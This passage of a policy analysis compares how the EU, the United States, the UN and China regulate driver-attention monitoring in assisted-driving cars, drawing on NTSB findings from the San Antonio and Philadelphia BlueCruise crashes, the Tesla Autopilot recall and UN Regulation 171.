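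n-tv found testers annoyed by the beeping in July 2026. Beyond such impressions there is little to go on. Nobody appears to have published how many European drivers turn the warnings off, or how often production cars give false ones. There is also no published measurement of whether the warnings prevent crashes in passenger cars, which Seeing Machines leaves to future research. The nearest result comes from commercial vehicles, where Fitzharris and colleagues found in 2017 that alerts in the cab reduced drowsiness events by 66 percent. These were events that the monitoring system detected, not crashes, and a professional driver with an employer has other reasons to respond.

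### Too weak or too early

Safety advocates can fairly say that the law requires too little. The Commission estimates that distraction contributes to 10 to 30 percent of crashes in Europe, and fatigue to 10 to 25 percent. Given that much harm, a rule that doesn't catch a driver typing in short bursts looks weak. The Commission says it had limited experience with systems on the market and wanted to leave room for innovation. It reported general support from national experts and other interested parties, and recorded no objections from industry. Some of them still had questions about the details of the distraction rule, which the Commission answered in *ADDW Q&A* (2025), published seven months after the first deadline.

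The opposite complaint, that Europe acted before it knew whether the warnings work, also has some merit. In 2019 the legislators had good evidence that looking away is dangerous, but they had no test for the warnings, and the cameras were mostly in luxury cars. Four years later the Commission had a repeatable test that measured something much closer to attention than a hand on the wheel, but it still had no evidence that cars that pass the test have fewer crashes.

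The EU's low standard limits the harm from a mistake in either direction. If the warnings prove useless, drivers will have paid for a camera and put up with some beeping. If they prove useful but too lenient, makers can meet at least part of a stricter rule with better software, because the camera is already in the car. The EU's choice is therefore easier to correct than most early mandates, and far easier than a decision to leave the camera out.

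Other countries adopted the tests without waiting for results. Australia submitted a UN version of the distraction rule in July 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced driver distraction warning systems*, 2025). In March 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 182 on drowsiness and Regulation 183 on distraction, each by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). Both regulations are based on the EU acts and were due to enter into force on 20 October. They set a common standard for cars that have such systems, but each country decides whether to require the systems.

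The Commission's revision is due by July 2027, a year after the rule reached all new cars. That leaves very little time to collect crash data, and the privacy limits make collecting it harder. A Level 3 car must record every takeover request, but the EU does not require the distraction system to log its warnings or how often drivers silence it, and the closed-loop requirement discourages carmakers from collecting these figures. Anonymous totals for each model would show the system's effect without identifying anybody. Without them, researchers will have to compare crash rates in the same models before and after they got the camera, and separate its effect from that of the other safety systems that the 2019 regulation required.

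## The United States relies on recalls and investigations, 2021 to 2026

The United States had no counterpart to the European camera rule. NHTSA set no standard for driver monitoring in any car, including Level 2 cars, and relied on investigations and recalls, as it usually does under self-certification. The agency needs to know about crashes to do this, so in 2021 it ordered companies to report them.

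### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required makers to report certain crashes since mid-2021. For Level 2 systems, it covers crashes in which the system was in use within 30 seconds of the event, so a crash still counts if the system switched off just before it. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), makers had to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. They had one day to report the most serious crashes after learning of them, and five days for the rest. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

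Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about, and some know about far more of their crashes than others. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. No other carmaker had reported more than 99, and nine had reported fewer than 10. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's cars also sent data, but it didn't show whether an airbag had gone off, so Ford depended largely on drivers to tell it about crashes.

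Better data links explain only part of the difference. Without any automatic reports, Tesla would still have reported about 400 crashes, four times as many as the next maker. Its owners may use the system for more miles, or the system may crash more often. The data can't settle this because the order doesn't require makers to report how far people drive with the system on. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Among large makers other than Tesla, 54 percent of 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane, yet most of these companies had reported very few crashes.

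### The Tesla recall

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles were attending. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. About half were irrelevant or lacked enough data. The other 467 fell into these groups:

- 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe
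- 145 cases of leaving the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet
- 111 cases of leaving the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

NHTSA had enough detail on 109 crashes to work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system would work.

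Tesla did not accept this analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It sent the remedy as a software update, so owners didn't need to visit a garage. The update made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched on the automatic steering, used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights. It also suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autopilot without the cabin camera, which many older Teslas lacked.

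In April 2024, NHTSA closed the first investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency soon listed 20 such crashes. Its early tests of updated cars also raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

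The recall shows an advantage of the American approach. A new safety standard normally applies only to new cars, whereas this update reached most of the two million existing ones within weeks. But NHTSA had no standard for judging the update, so it could not test a car on a track and pass or fail it. It had to wait for more crashes and argue about what they meant. Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little unless the agency knows how many there would have been under the old software.

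### IIHS rates the safeguards

In March 2024 IIHS, the insurers' research body, published its first ratings of how well Level 2 systems keep drivers involved. It tested 14 systems and rated 11 of them poor, including Ford's hands-free BlueCruise and both Tesla systems. General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were rated marginal. Only Teammate, on the Lexus LS, was rated acceptable, and none was rated good.

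The IIHS tests cover the car's response as well as its sensors. If a driver looks away or isn't ready to take the wheel, the car should give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Within 20 seconds it should add a third kind or begin to slow down. Testers hold up an object shaped like a phone and hang a weight on the steering wheel to see whether the system registers it as a hand. IIHS also marks a system down if it works with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

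The NTSB later wrote that IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, but a system could compare favourably without having strong safeguards, because IIHS rated 11 of the 14 poor. Buyers can learn from the ratings which safeguards a car has, but the ratings don't yet show that better-rated cars crash less. IIHS also compared crash rates for certain Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems, and found no reduction from the systems themselves. It concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. A regulator therefore can't easily excuse weak monitoring by arguing that the automation saves lives anyway.

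### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. It was running BlueCruise, a system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways and monitors the driver through a camera on the steering column. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. Investigators never established why it had stopped, but its driver was very drunk. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

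The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already steered around it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

At that speed, he could not count on the car to stop. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the object might be a road sign or a bridge, and braking for it could cause a crash. The owner's manual didn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the system to react to a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark.

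The monitoring system recorded where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds. BlueCruise gave an alert after 5 seconds of continuous looking away, and a look at the road of only 0.2 seconds reset the timer:

| Driver looks at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
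| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

He looked away for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He could have driven like this all the way to Houston without hearing a warning. Each glance at the screen was also within the 2-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines.

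Euro NCAP limits repeated short looks away from the road to a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. In the version that the NTSB used for comparison, looking at the road for 2 seconds resets the total. None of the driver's looks at the road came close to 2 seconds, so he would have reached the limit after 12.5 seconds if he had continued this pattern.

It is less certain that such a system would have prevented this crash. BlueCruise had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. If he never looked at the road for a full 2 seconds between those alerts, the Euro NCAP total would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert. If he did, the count would have restarted and might have been only 4 seconds when he hit the Honda. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but that includes all of the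 first long look, most of which came slightly before that period.

Under Euro NCAP's separate limit of 3 seconds for a single look, both alerts would have come at least 2 seconds earlier. But the Honda was already in view when the second alert sounded. The driver must have looked up, and within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again. A warning can make a driver look at the road without making him understand what he sees, as in the takeover experiments. BlueCruise would have slowed the car if he had ignored the alerts, but it had no stronger response to a driver who repeatedly looked up when alerted and then looked away again.

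### Philadelphia, March 2024, and the phone test

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

The monitoring system recorded that she had looked at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, showed her left hand around a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

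In November 2024 investigators tested whether a phone in that position could deceive the system. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and asked him to look at several points while they read off where the system thought he was looking:

| Where the man looked | System's result without a phone | System's result while he held a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windscreen |
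| Lower part of the windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments | Instruments, but one spot alternated with the windscreen |

The result was the same whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera on the steering column captured his face but not the space between the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the direction of his gaze well enough but could not detect that a phone blocked his view.

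The test used one man in one parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, but it still establishes that the weakness existed. It was also cheap and easy to repeat, and Euro NCAP already had a similar phone test. These facts weaken any claim that regulators can't write an objective test for this kind of misuse.

The Philadelphia crash supports the case for better monitoring less clearly than the San Antonio crash does. At the speed limit, the driver would have had nearly 8 seconds to see the stopped cars instead of about 5. Another car had swerved around the stopped cars just ahead of her and may have hidden them for part of that time. A phone alert might not have been enough for someone so drunk. The NTSB blamed a combination of impairment, distraction and speed, and criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise so far above the limit.

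### The missing data

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum. The NTSB told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened. Both cars could send data to the company, but Ford had not designed those transmissions to report crashes.

The records in the cars were also incomplete. In San Antonio, the car's main BlueCruise computer saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the computer had lost power, though the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. In Philadelphia, the car's main BlueCruise computer saved images of 120 by 160 pixels from only the last 2 seconds before impact, which was too short a period to show when the car ahead had swerved away. Neither car recorded whether the driver had switched on the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit. Investigators needed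 Ford's help and a special tool to read much of the data. Without that help and the tool, the police couldn't have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

Ford broke no rule by leaving these gaps. US crash recorders must store basic facts such as speed and braking, but the rule doesn't cover automation. NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds in 2024. It also planned to consider adding automation data, but dropped the plan in 2025. The EU has required recorders in new models since July 2022 to store the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. UN rules require Level 3 cars to record whether the driver or the system was driving. The US doesn't require this of Level 2 cars, even though they rely far more on their drivers.

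### What became of the earlier requests

The NTSB's 2026 report also settled the status of several requests it had made after earlier Tesla crashes:

| Request | Addressed to | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: define the data needed to investigate automation | Department of Transportation | Closed, unacceptable action |
| 2017: use that definition for new cars, and require reports of crashes and miles driven | NHTSA | Closed, unacceptable action |
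| 2017: find a better measure of engagement than steering torque | Six carmakers | Open, with an acceptable response from five |
| 2020: develop a driver-monitoring standard for Level 2, then require it | NHTSA | Closed, acceptable action |
| 2020: help develop that standard | SAE International | Closed, no response received |

NHTSA had produced no standard, so "acceptable action" is a generous description. The NTSB credited the agency for continuing its research. In July 2025, NHTSA said that SAE had shown little interest in working on a standard, but that NHTSA had the expertise to write one alone. It presented early research results that November.

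The NTSB replaced the old requests with more specific ones. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. The NTSB also wanted these cars to record how the automation was working and notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring in the same ways, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines for designing Level 2 systems as a whole.

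None of this is binding. NTSB (2026) sent letters on 14 April asking for replies within 90 days, but the report containing its request on data recording had already classed the response to that request as unacceptable. NHTSA opened its own defect investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved it to a more detailed stage in January 2025.

Even an order from Congress doesn't guarantee a standard. A 2021 law required a final rule by November 2024 on technology to stop impaired people from driving. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000, but by March 2026 it still had no date for a proposed rule. NHTSA lacked a workable test despite its deadline, whereas the European Commission had written one before its own deadline.

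### The case for waiting

NHTSA had some good reasons not to write a monitoring standard early. A rule from 2016 or 2017 might well have required torque sensing, as the UN rule did in practice. Super Cruise and BlueCruise came with cameras even though no American rule required them. The NTSB called Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor an improvement on torque sensing alone.

US standards also need objective, repeatable tests, and a badly chosen test can bind automakers for decades. In January 2026 the Department of Transportation complained in the Federal Register (2026) that many safety standards still describe hardware from the 1970s and 1980s.

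The agency's strongest recent evidence concerns automatic emergency braking. A rule from May 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake at least partly at up to 90 mph. The original deadline for most makers was September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In early tests, 2025 models had struggled at high speeds and in poor light, and the agency's head said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". If makers can't yet meet a standard for braking, which testers can measure precisely, a strict standard for attention could also demand too much.

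But slow progress on braking also makes driver monitoring more urgent, because if better automatic braking comes two years later, cars will depend on an attentive driver for two more years. The two Ford crashes involved stationary vehicles, high speed and darkness, conditions in which the braking systems struggled. The NTSB had noted that the new rule covers such conditions. It calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to under 1 percent.

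### What waiting cost

Without an American monitoring standard, each maker chose its own thresholds, and drivers got very uneven protection. Owners also formed very different ideas of what their cars could do. In a survey of owners of three makes, cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent. Nobody knows how many deaths a standard would have prevented. Europe has no crash results for its own rule, and better monitoring might not have saved anyone in San Antonio or Philadelphia.

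In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that the government left carmakers to test against their own standards while IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports filled the gap. A car could still earn five stars from NHTSA without any technology to prevent a collision. Private ratings may influence carmakers who want a good score, but carmakers can ignore them.

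By the three checks, it was reasonable for NHTSA to wait in 2017, but from about 2024 the missing standard looks like a delayed mandate. In 2017 harm was on record, but the usual sensor was poor and there was no agreed test for anything better. By 2024 NHTSA had reviewed hundreds of Tesla crashes, Euro NCAP had been testing cameras for a year, IIHS had published its own procedure, and more than half of new models from major makers could steer themselves within a lane. The case for adopting either organization's test in full was still incomplete, because nobody had shown that cars that did well in these tests crashed less. But NHTSA could have set a modest "if-equipped" standard that stopped a 0.2-second glance from resetting the timer.

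The delay on data recording is much harder to defend. A recording rule doesn't need a valid measure of attention, and it lets carmakers change their sensors and warnings. It would also have given NHTSA the evidence it needed to judge Tesla's remedy and design a monitoring test. The NTSB asked for a recording rule in 2017, and the EU had one for new models in 2022.

### The brake pedal

While NHTSA had no interface rule for Level 2 cars, it was removing an old one for cars without drivers. The federal brake standard for light vehicles requires a pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. These requirements made sense when every car had a driver, but they are an obstacle for robotaxis that no human will drive.

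On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, under a different test procedure, and that cars with manual controls would remain under the old rules. NHTSA later gave the public 30 more days to comment, and it does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Until it does, makers must fit the pedal or obtain an exemption, as Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out.

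The old rule had already caused some harm. General Motors abandoned its driverless Origin in 2024, partly because it was unsure whether regulators would allow a vehicle without certain manual controls, Transport Topics reports. Other standards make similar assumptions about manual controls. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* reports that the agency has reviewed how 81 standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. In March, the agency proposed to drop the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls.

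Even so, the pedal rule wasn't premature. Shete (2026), in *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*, dates the rule's assumption that every light vehicle has a brake pedal back 31 years, and the assumption was correct for nearly all of that time. The standard specified both a stopping distance and a means of achieving it, and only the means now has to change. A monitoring rule for Level 2 cars could avoid even this problem if it applied only where a person has to supervise the driving, since it would then stop applying to cars that needed no supervisor without having to be amended.

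## UN and Chinese standards for assisted driving, 2022 to 2027

UN Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, is a monitoring rule that applies only where a person has to supervise the driving. It covers Level 2 systems in vehicles from small cars to heavy lorries. China's compulsory standard for the same kind of system, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. UN countries have already amended Regulation 171 twice to let cars do more by themselves. China followed those changes closely and issued its standard only when well over half of its new cars had such systems.

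### Hands and eyes together

Regulation 79 requires only that a car check for hands on the wheel, while Regulation 171 requires it to check the driver's eyes as well. The driver counts as looking away when their gaze is outside every area that matters for driving at that moment. The carmaker defines those areas but must not include the dashboard or the instrument panel. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) explains that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed this exclusion. Carmakers often show driving information on the same screen as music and apps, so without the exclusion a car might not have counted a driver choosing a song as looking away.

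The United Nations text of 2024 sets these latest times for the car's response at any speed above 10 km/h:

| Time since the lapse began | Driver's hands are off the wheel | Driver's eyes are off the road | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Picture asking the driver to hold the wheel | Visual warning, normally with a sound or vibration | 181 m |
| 8 s | – | Stronger warning, always with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
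| 13 s | – | Alert telling the driver to take over at once | 469 m |
| 15 s | Sound or vibration added | – | 542 m |
| 18 s | – | Car begins to stop | 650 m |
| 25 s | Car begins to stop | – | 903 m |

If the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, it may wait up to 5 seconds longer before the first hand warning, which also delays the later steps for hands. The car may also skip stages or start with a stronger one.

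The last step is the biggest improvement on Regulation 79, which let a car wait a minute and then stop steering. A car approved under Regulation 171 must bring itself to a safe stop. If it offers lane changes that the driver confirms, it must also be able to change lanes on a motorway during this manoeuvre, so that it can stop in a slower or emergency lane where possible.

The regulation also requires a lockout for the rest of the trip, but only after the car has begun more than one such stop. A driver who answers every warning and then looks away again can keep doing so without triggering the lockout. The driver in the Williston crash did much the same, answering seven warnings in 37 minutes.

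### Numbers that match Ford's

Mütze welcomed the eye check but thought 5 seconds was far too long, because glances of more than 2 seconds at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash. He said the drafters arrived at 5 seconds by simplifying the EU's limit for ordinary cars, which is 3.5 seconds plus another 1.5 in difficult conditions. The simplified limit gave drivers the extra time in all conditions. He asked the countries to adopt 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2, but they kept 5.

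In Europe, a car may suspend its ordinary distraction warning while a Level 2 system with suitable monitoring is running. So at 130 km/h, a driver who looks down at their lap gets a warning after 126 metres when driving by hand, but may travel 181 metres before the first warning with the automation on. Drivers are more likely to look away when a car steers itself, so the shorter limit would make more sense for the assisted car. Regulation 171 covers more directions of gaze than the EU rule, which partly makes up for the longer delay.

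A look at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count as renewed attention. Ford's BlueCruise used the same 5-second and 200-millisecond thresholds, so the San Antonio driver's short looks away set off no alert just before the crash. The UN drafters seem to have anticipated this weakness, because they also require a strategy for repeated short glances. A carmaker could require a longer look at the road before the timer resets, or warn the driver immediately. The drafters set no figure, so the approval authority has to judge whether the strategy is good enough.

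Other requirements relate to problems in the two Ford crashes. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the Level 2 system must not suppress it. The system must also try to determine the local speed limit and reduce its maximum speed when it detects a lower limit, although the maker may let the driver reject the change. This speed requirement might have slowed the Ford that sped through roadworks in Philadelphia.

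### How an authority judges attention

Regulation 79 had a timed track test for the warnings that tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. The newer regulation relies more on the manufacturer's own documents, because one test can't cover everything a Level 2 system may do. The manufacturer declares what its system can and cannot handle. The authority then audits the design and tests the system on a track and on public roads.

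The drafters used three verb forms for three kinds of requirement. "Shall" marks a requirement that the car must always meet. "Shall aim to" marks one that the car may fail to meet in some circumstances, such as avoiding a collision after detecting the risk. "Shall be designed to" marks one that an authority can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring performance. The general duty to keep the driver engaged uses "shall be designed to", whereas the warning times use "shall". An authority can therefore time the warnings exactly but must judge whether the design as a whole keeps drivers attentive.

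According to the introduction to the regulation, monitoring detects physical signs but can't directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road, and a better system is more likely to make drivers trust it too much. Makers must therefore guard against foreseeable misuse and may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its limits.

### Reports from cars on the road

No approval test can settle these questions, so the regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence. When a manufacturer learns of a crash that injured someone enough to need medical help, or that set off an airbag or similar protection, it must tell the approval authority as soon as practical. This duty applies if the system was on at the time of the crash or during the 5 seconds before. The American reporting order extends this window to 30 seconds, so it covers more crashes that happen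 shortly after a driver takes over.

The maker must then investigate whether the system contributed and say what it will change if it did. At least once a year it must also report:

- the number of equipped vehicles, and the distance they covered with the system active and on standby
- known serious crashes
- the number of times the car began to stop because the driver did not respond
- the number of times the system switched itself off, and why
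- the share of assisted distance driven with a set speed above the detected limit.

American investigators asked for the distance figure in 2017 and never got it. An authority can use it to calculate a crash rate and compare models fairly, provided that makers learn of most crashes. But the list leaves out ordinary warnings, so an authority could learn that a model stopped for ten unresponsive drivers but not how many warnings its other drivers received.

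ETSC complains that Europe is still "driving blind" because no central EU agency collects data on assisted-driving crashes and investigates them. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) contrasts this with the United States, where makers report to one regulator that can order recalls. The criticism is fair, although Europe now requires some data that the United States lacks. Under the 2024 text, a maker reports to its approval authority, which must inform all the other authorities only when the car needs a remedy. UN countries later voted 41 to none for guidance on sharing incident information through a common database, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025).

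### From confirming a manoeuvre to vetoing it

The 2024 text allowed an assisted lane change if the driver commanded it, or if the car proposed it and the driver confirmed. A proposal works much like an approval prompt from a software agent. The drafters tried to prevent needless prompts by allowing a proposal only when there was a justifiable reason for the lane change. Even after the driver agreed, the car had to check that the reason still existed and that its path was clear.

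The drafters also left numbered paragraphs empty for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts without asking. They had even written that the car should give at least 3 seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible. They filled many of these gaps quickly:

| Version of Regulation 171 | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hands on the wheel; driver commands or confirms manoeuvres | In force since 22 September 2024 |
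| 01 series | Car may withhold requests to hold the wheel on motorways, and may start manoeuvres there | In force since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Car may also start manoeuvres on other roads, and on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel | Adopted in June 2026 |

The proposal for the 01 series of amendments dates from December 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The UN notified countries of the amendments on 26 March 2025, and they became binding that September (United Nations, 2025) because no country applying the regulation objected within the six months allowed.

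The 02 series went through a UN working party in January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes it as extending what the car may do while strengthening the monitoring and warnings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June. The usual six-month objection period had not ended by early December, so the 02 series was not yet in force. It can take effect around the turn of the year at the earliest.

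When the car starts a manoeuvre itself, the driver no longer approves each lane change but has to notice the announcement and veto a bad one. If the driver misses the announcement, the car changes lanes anyway, whereas a missed proposal would have left it in its lane. With three seconds' notice at 130 km/h, the driver has 108 metres to check the mirrors and decide. In the German insurers' study, it took 12 to 15 seconds for nearly all the distracted drivers to look at a mirror, but they had been reading or playing a game, which no Level 2 driver may do.

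### The objections to hands-free driving

In January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that combining hands-free driving with manoeuvres started by the car might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The distinction matters legally because, with assisted driving, the driver remains just as responsible when the car does more. If the car overtakes by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, the driver is still responsible for the manoeuvre.

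ETSC objected that the main safeguard only checks that the driver is looking ahead, which doesn't prove the driver is ready to act. A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and an eye tracker can't detect that. ETSC also expected people to become less attentive as the car did more. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, called it "a recipe for disaster" to have people watch a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

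China's representative asked why the regulation changed so often, whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated safety before amending them. Norway asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier versions. That explains the frequent amendments but doesn't answer the questions about safety evidence. The chair of the working party added that every regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited all delegations to send data.

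There is still a reasonable case for dropping the hand check on motorways. The Volvo and Tesla field studies suggest that the check annoys attentive drivers and misses most distracted ones. Allowing hands-free driving also gives carmakers in Europe a stronger reason to fit good cameras.

But even if holding the wheel proves little about attention, it may help the driver correct the car sooner, as the Mountain View driver's two earlier corrections suggest. A hands-free driver has to reach for the wheel first, and that delay matters more if the car is about to change lanes. The first amendment's motorway limit was a sensible way to contain this risk, since motorways have no pedestrians or oncoming cars. The 02 series keeps hands-free driving off city streets, although the car may start manoeuvres there if the driver holds the wheel. Its weakest point is on the motorway, where it requires neither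 a hand on the wheel nor the driver's confirmation. Nearly all the protection then depends on the eye check, and the session report mentions no trial of that combination.

In April 2026 the drafting group proposed widening the permissions further, to allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, a new category outside the existing definition of a motorway (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal under the first amendments). At the working party's May session, Norway asked what safety benefit the category would bring, and China said it did not fit Chinese road classes. France said the category was intended only for the 02 series. The working party sent an amended text to the forum for a vote in November.

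### The Xiaomi crash and the Chinese standard

China doesn't apply UN regulations directly. Its carmakers put far more capable Level 2 systems on the road before the country had a compulsory standard for them. Many of these systems could follow a navigation route along an expressway, change lanes and take exits while the driver supervised.

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with such a system engaged. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other carriageway. According to data Xiaomi published, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. Between two and four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three people.

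The driver responded quickly by the standards of the takeover experiments, but had less than the 5 seconds given to the hurried group in the BMW simulator study. About eight minutes before the crash, the system had told the driver to hold the wheel. The published data do not establish whether the driver was watching the road just before the crash, so it is unclear how much a better driver-monitoring system would have helped. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the roadworks before the car did. A car that detected them sooner, or slowed down earlier, would have given even an inattentive driver a better chance.

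The crash drew wide attention in China to what carmakers promised about assisted driving. In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told them not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertising. In September it published a draft compulsory safety standard for Level 2 systems, from simple lane-keeping to the navigation-guided kind involved in the crash. The draft covered both the driver's behaviour and the car's own capabilities.

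China's final standard, GB 47955-2026, requires warnings when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, as Regulation 171 does. It also includes transition periods for manufacturers and a lockout for drivers who don't stay engaged. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while it developed its own standard.

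By June 2026, more than 60 percent of new cars in China had advanced driver assistance, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). That is well over ten million cars a year. Most of the systems in use on 1 January 2027 will therefore predate the standard, and owners may keep the cars for a decade or more.

### Rules for cars that drive themselves

The UN and China have also been writing broader rules for systems at Level 3 and above. The UN's Regulation 157 covers only driving in lane on motorway-like roads, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a general regulation on automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). It is Regulation 185 in the final text (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

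Manufacturers must show through testing, safety-management audits and continued monitoring that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the cars must record data. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum also adopted 92 amendments to adapt existing regulations to automated vehicles, addressing the same kind of problem as the American brake-pedal rule.

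On the same day, the forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries that write UN agreements into their national rules. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drafted it together, and 王 reports that China contributed dozens of technical proposals and test data. China had also drafted its own compulsory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which was going through approval in June. The standard sets safety requirements for each level and strengthens user training and information to discourage misuse and excessive trust.

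China thus prepared its automated-driving standard while automated cars were still rare, but its Level 2 standard came after Level 2 cars were in mass use. The difference is understandable. A Level 3 or 4 car takes responsibility for the driving, so an authority can hardly approve one without deciding what it must be able to do. With Level 2, officials can tell themselves that the driver will deal with the car's mistakes.

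### Amending early or waiting for the market

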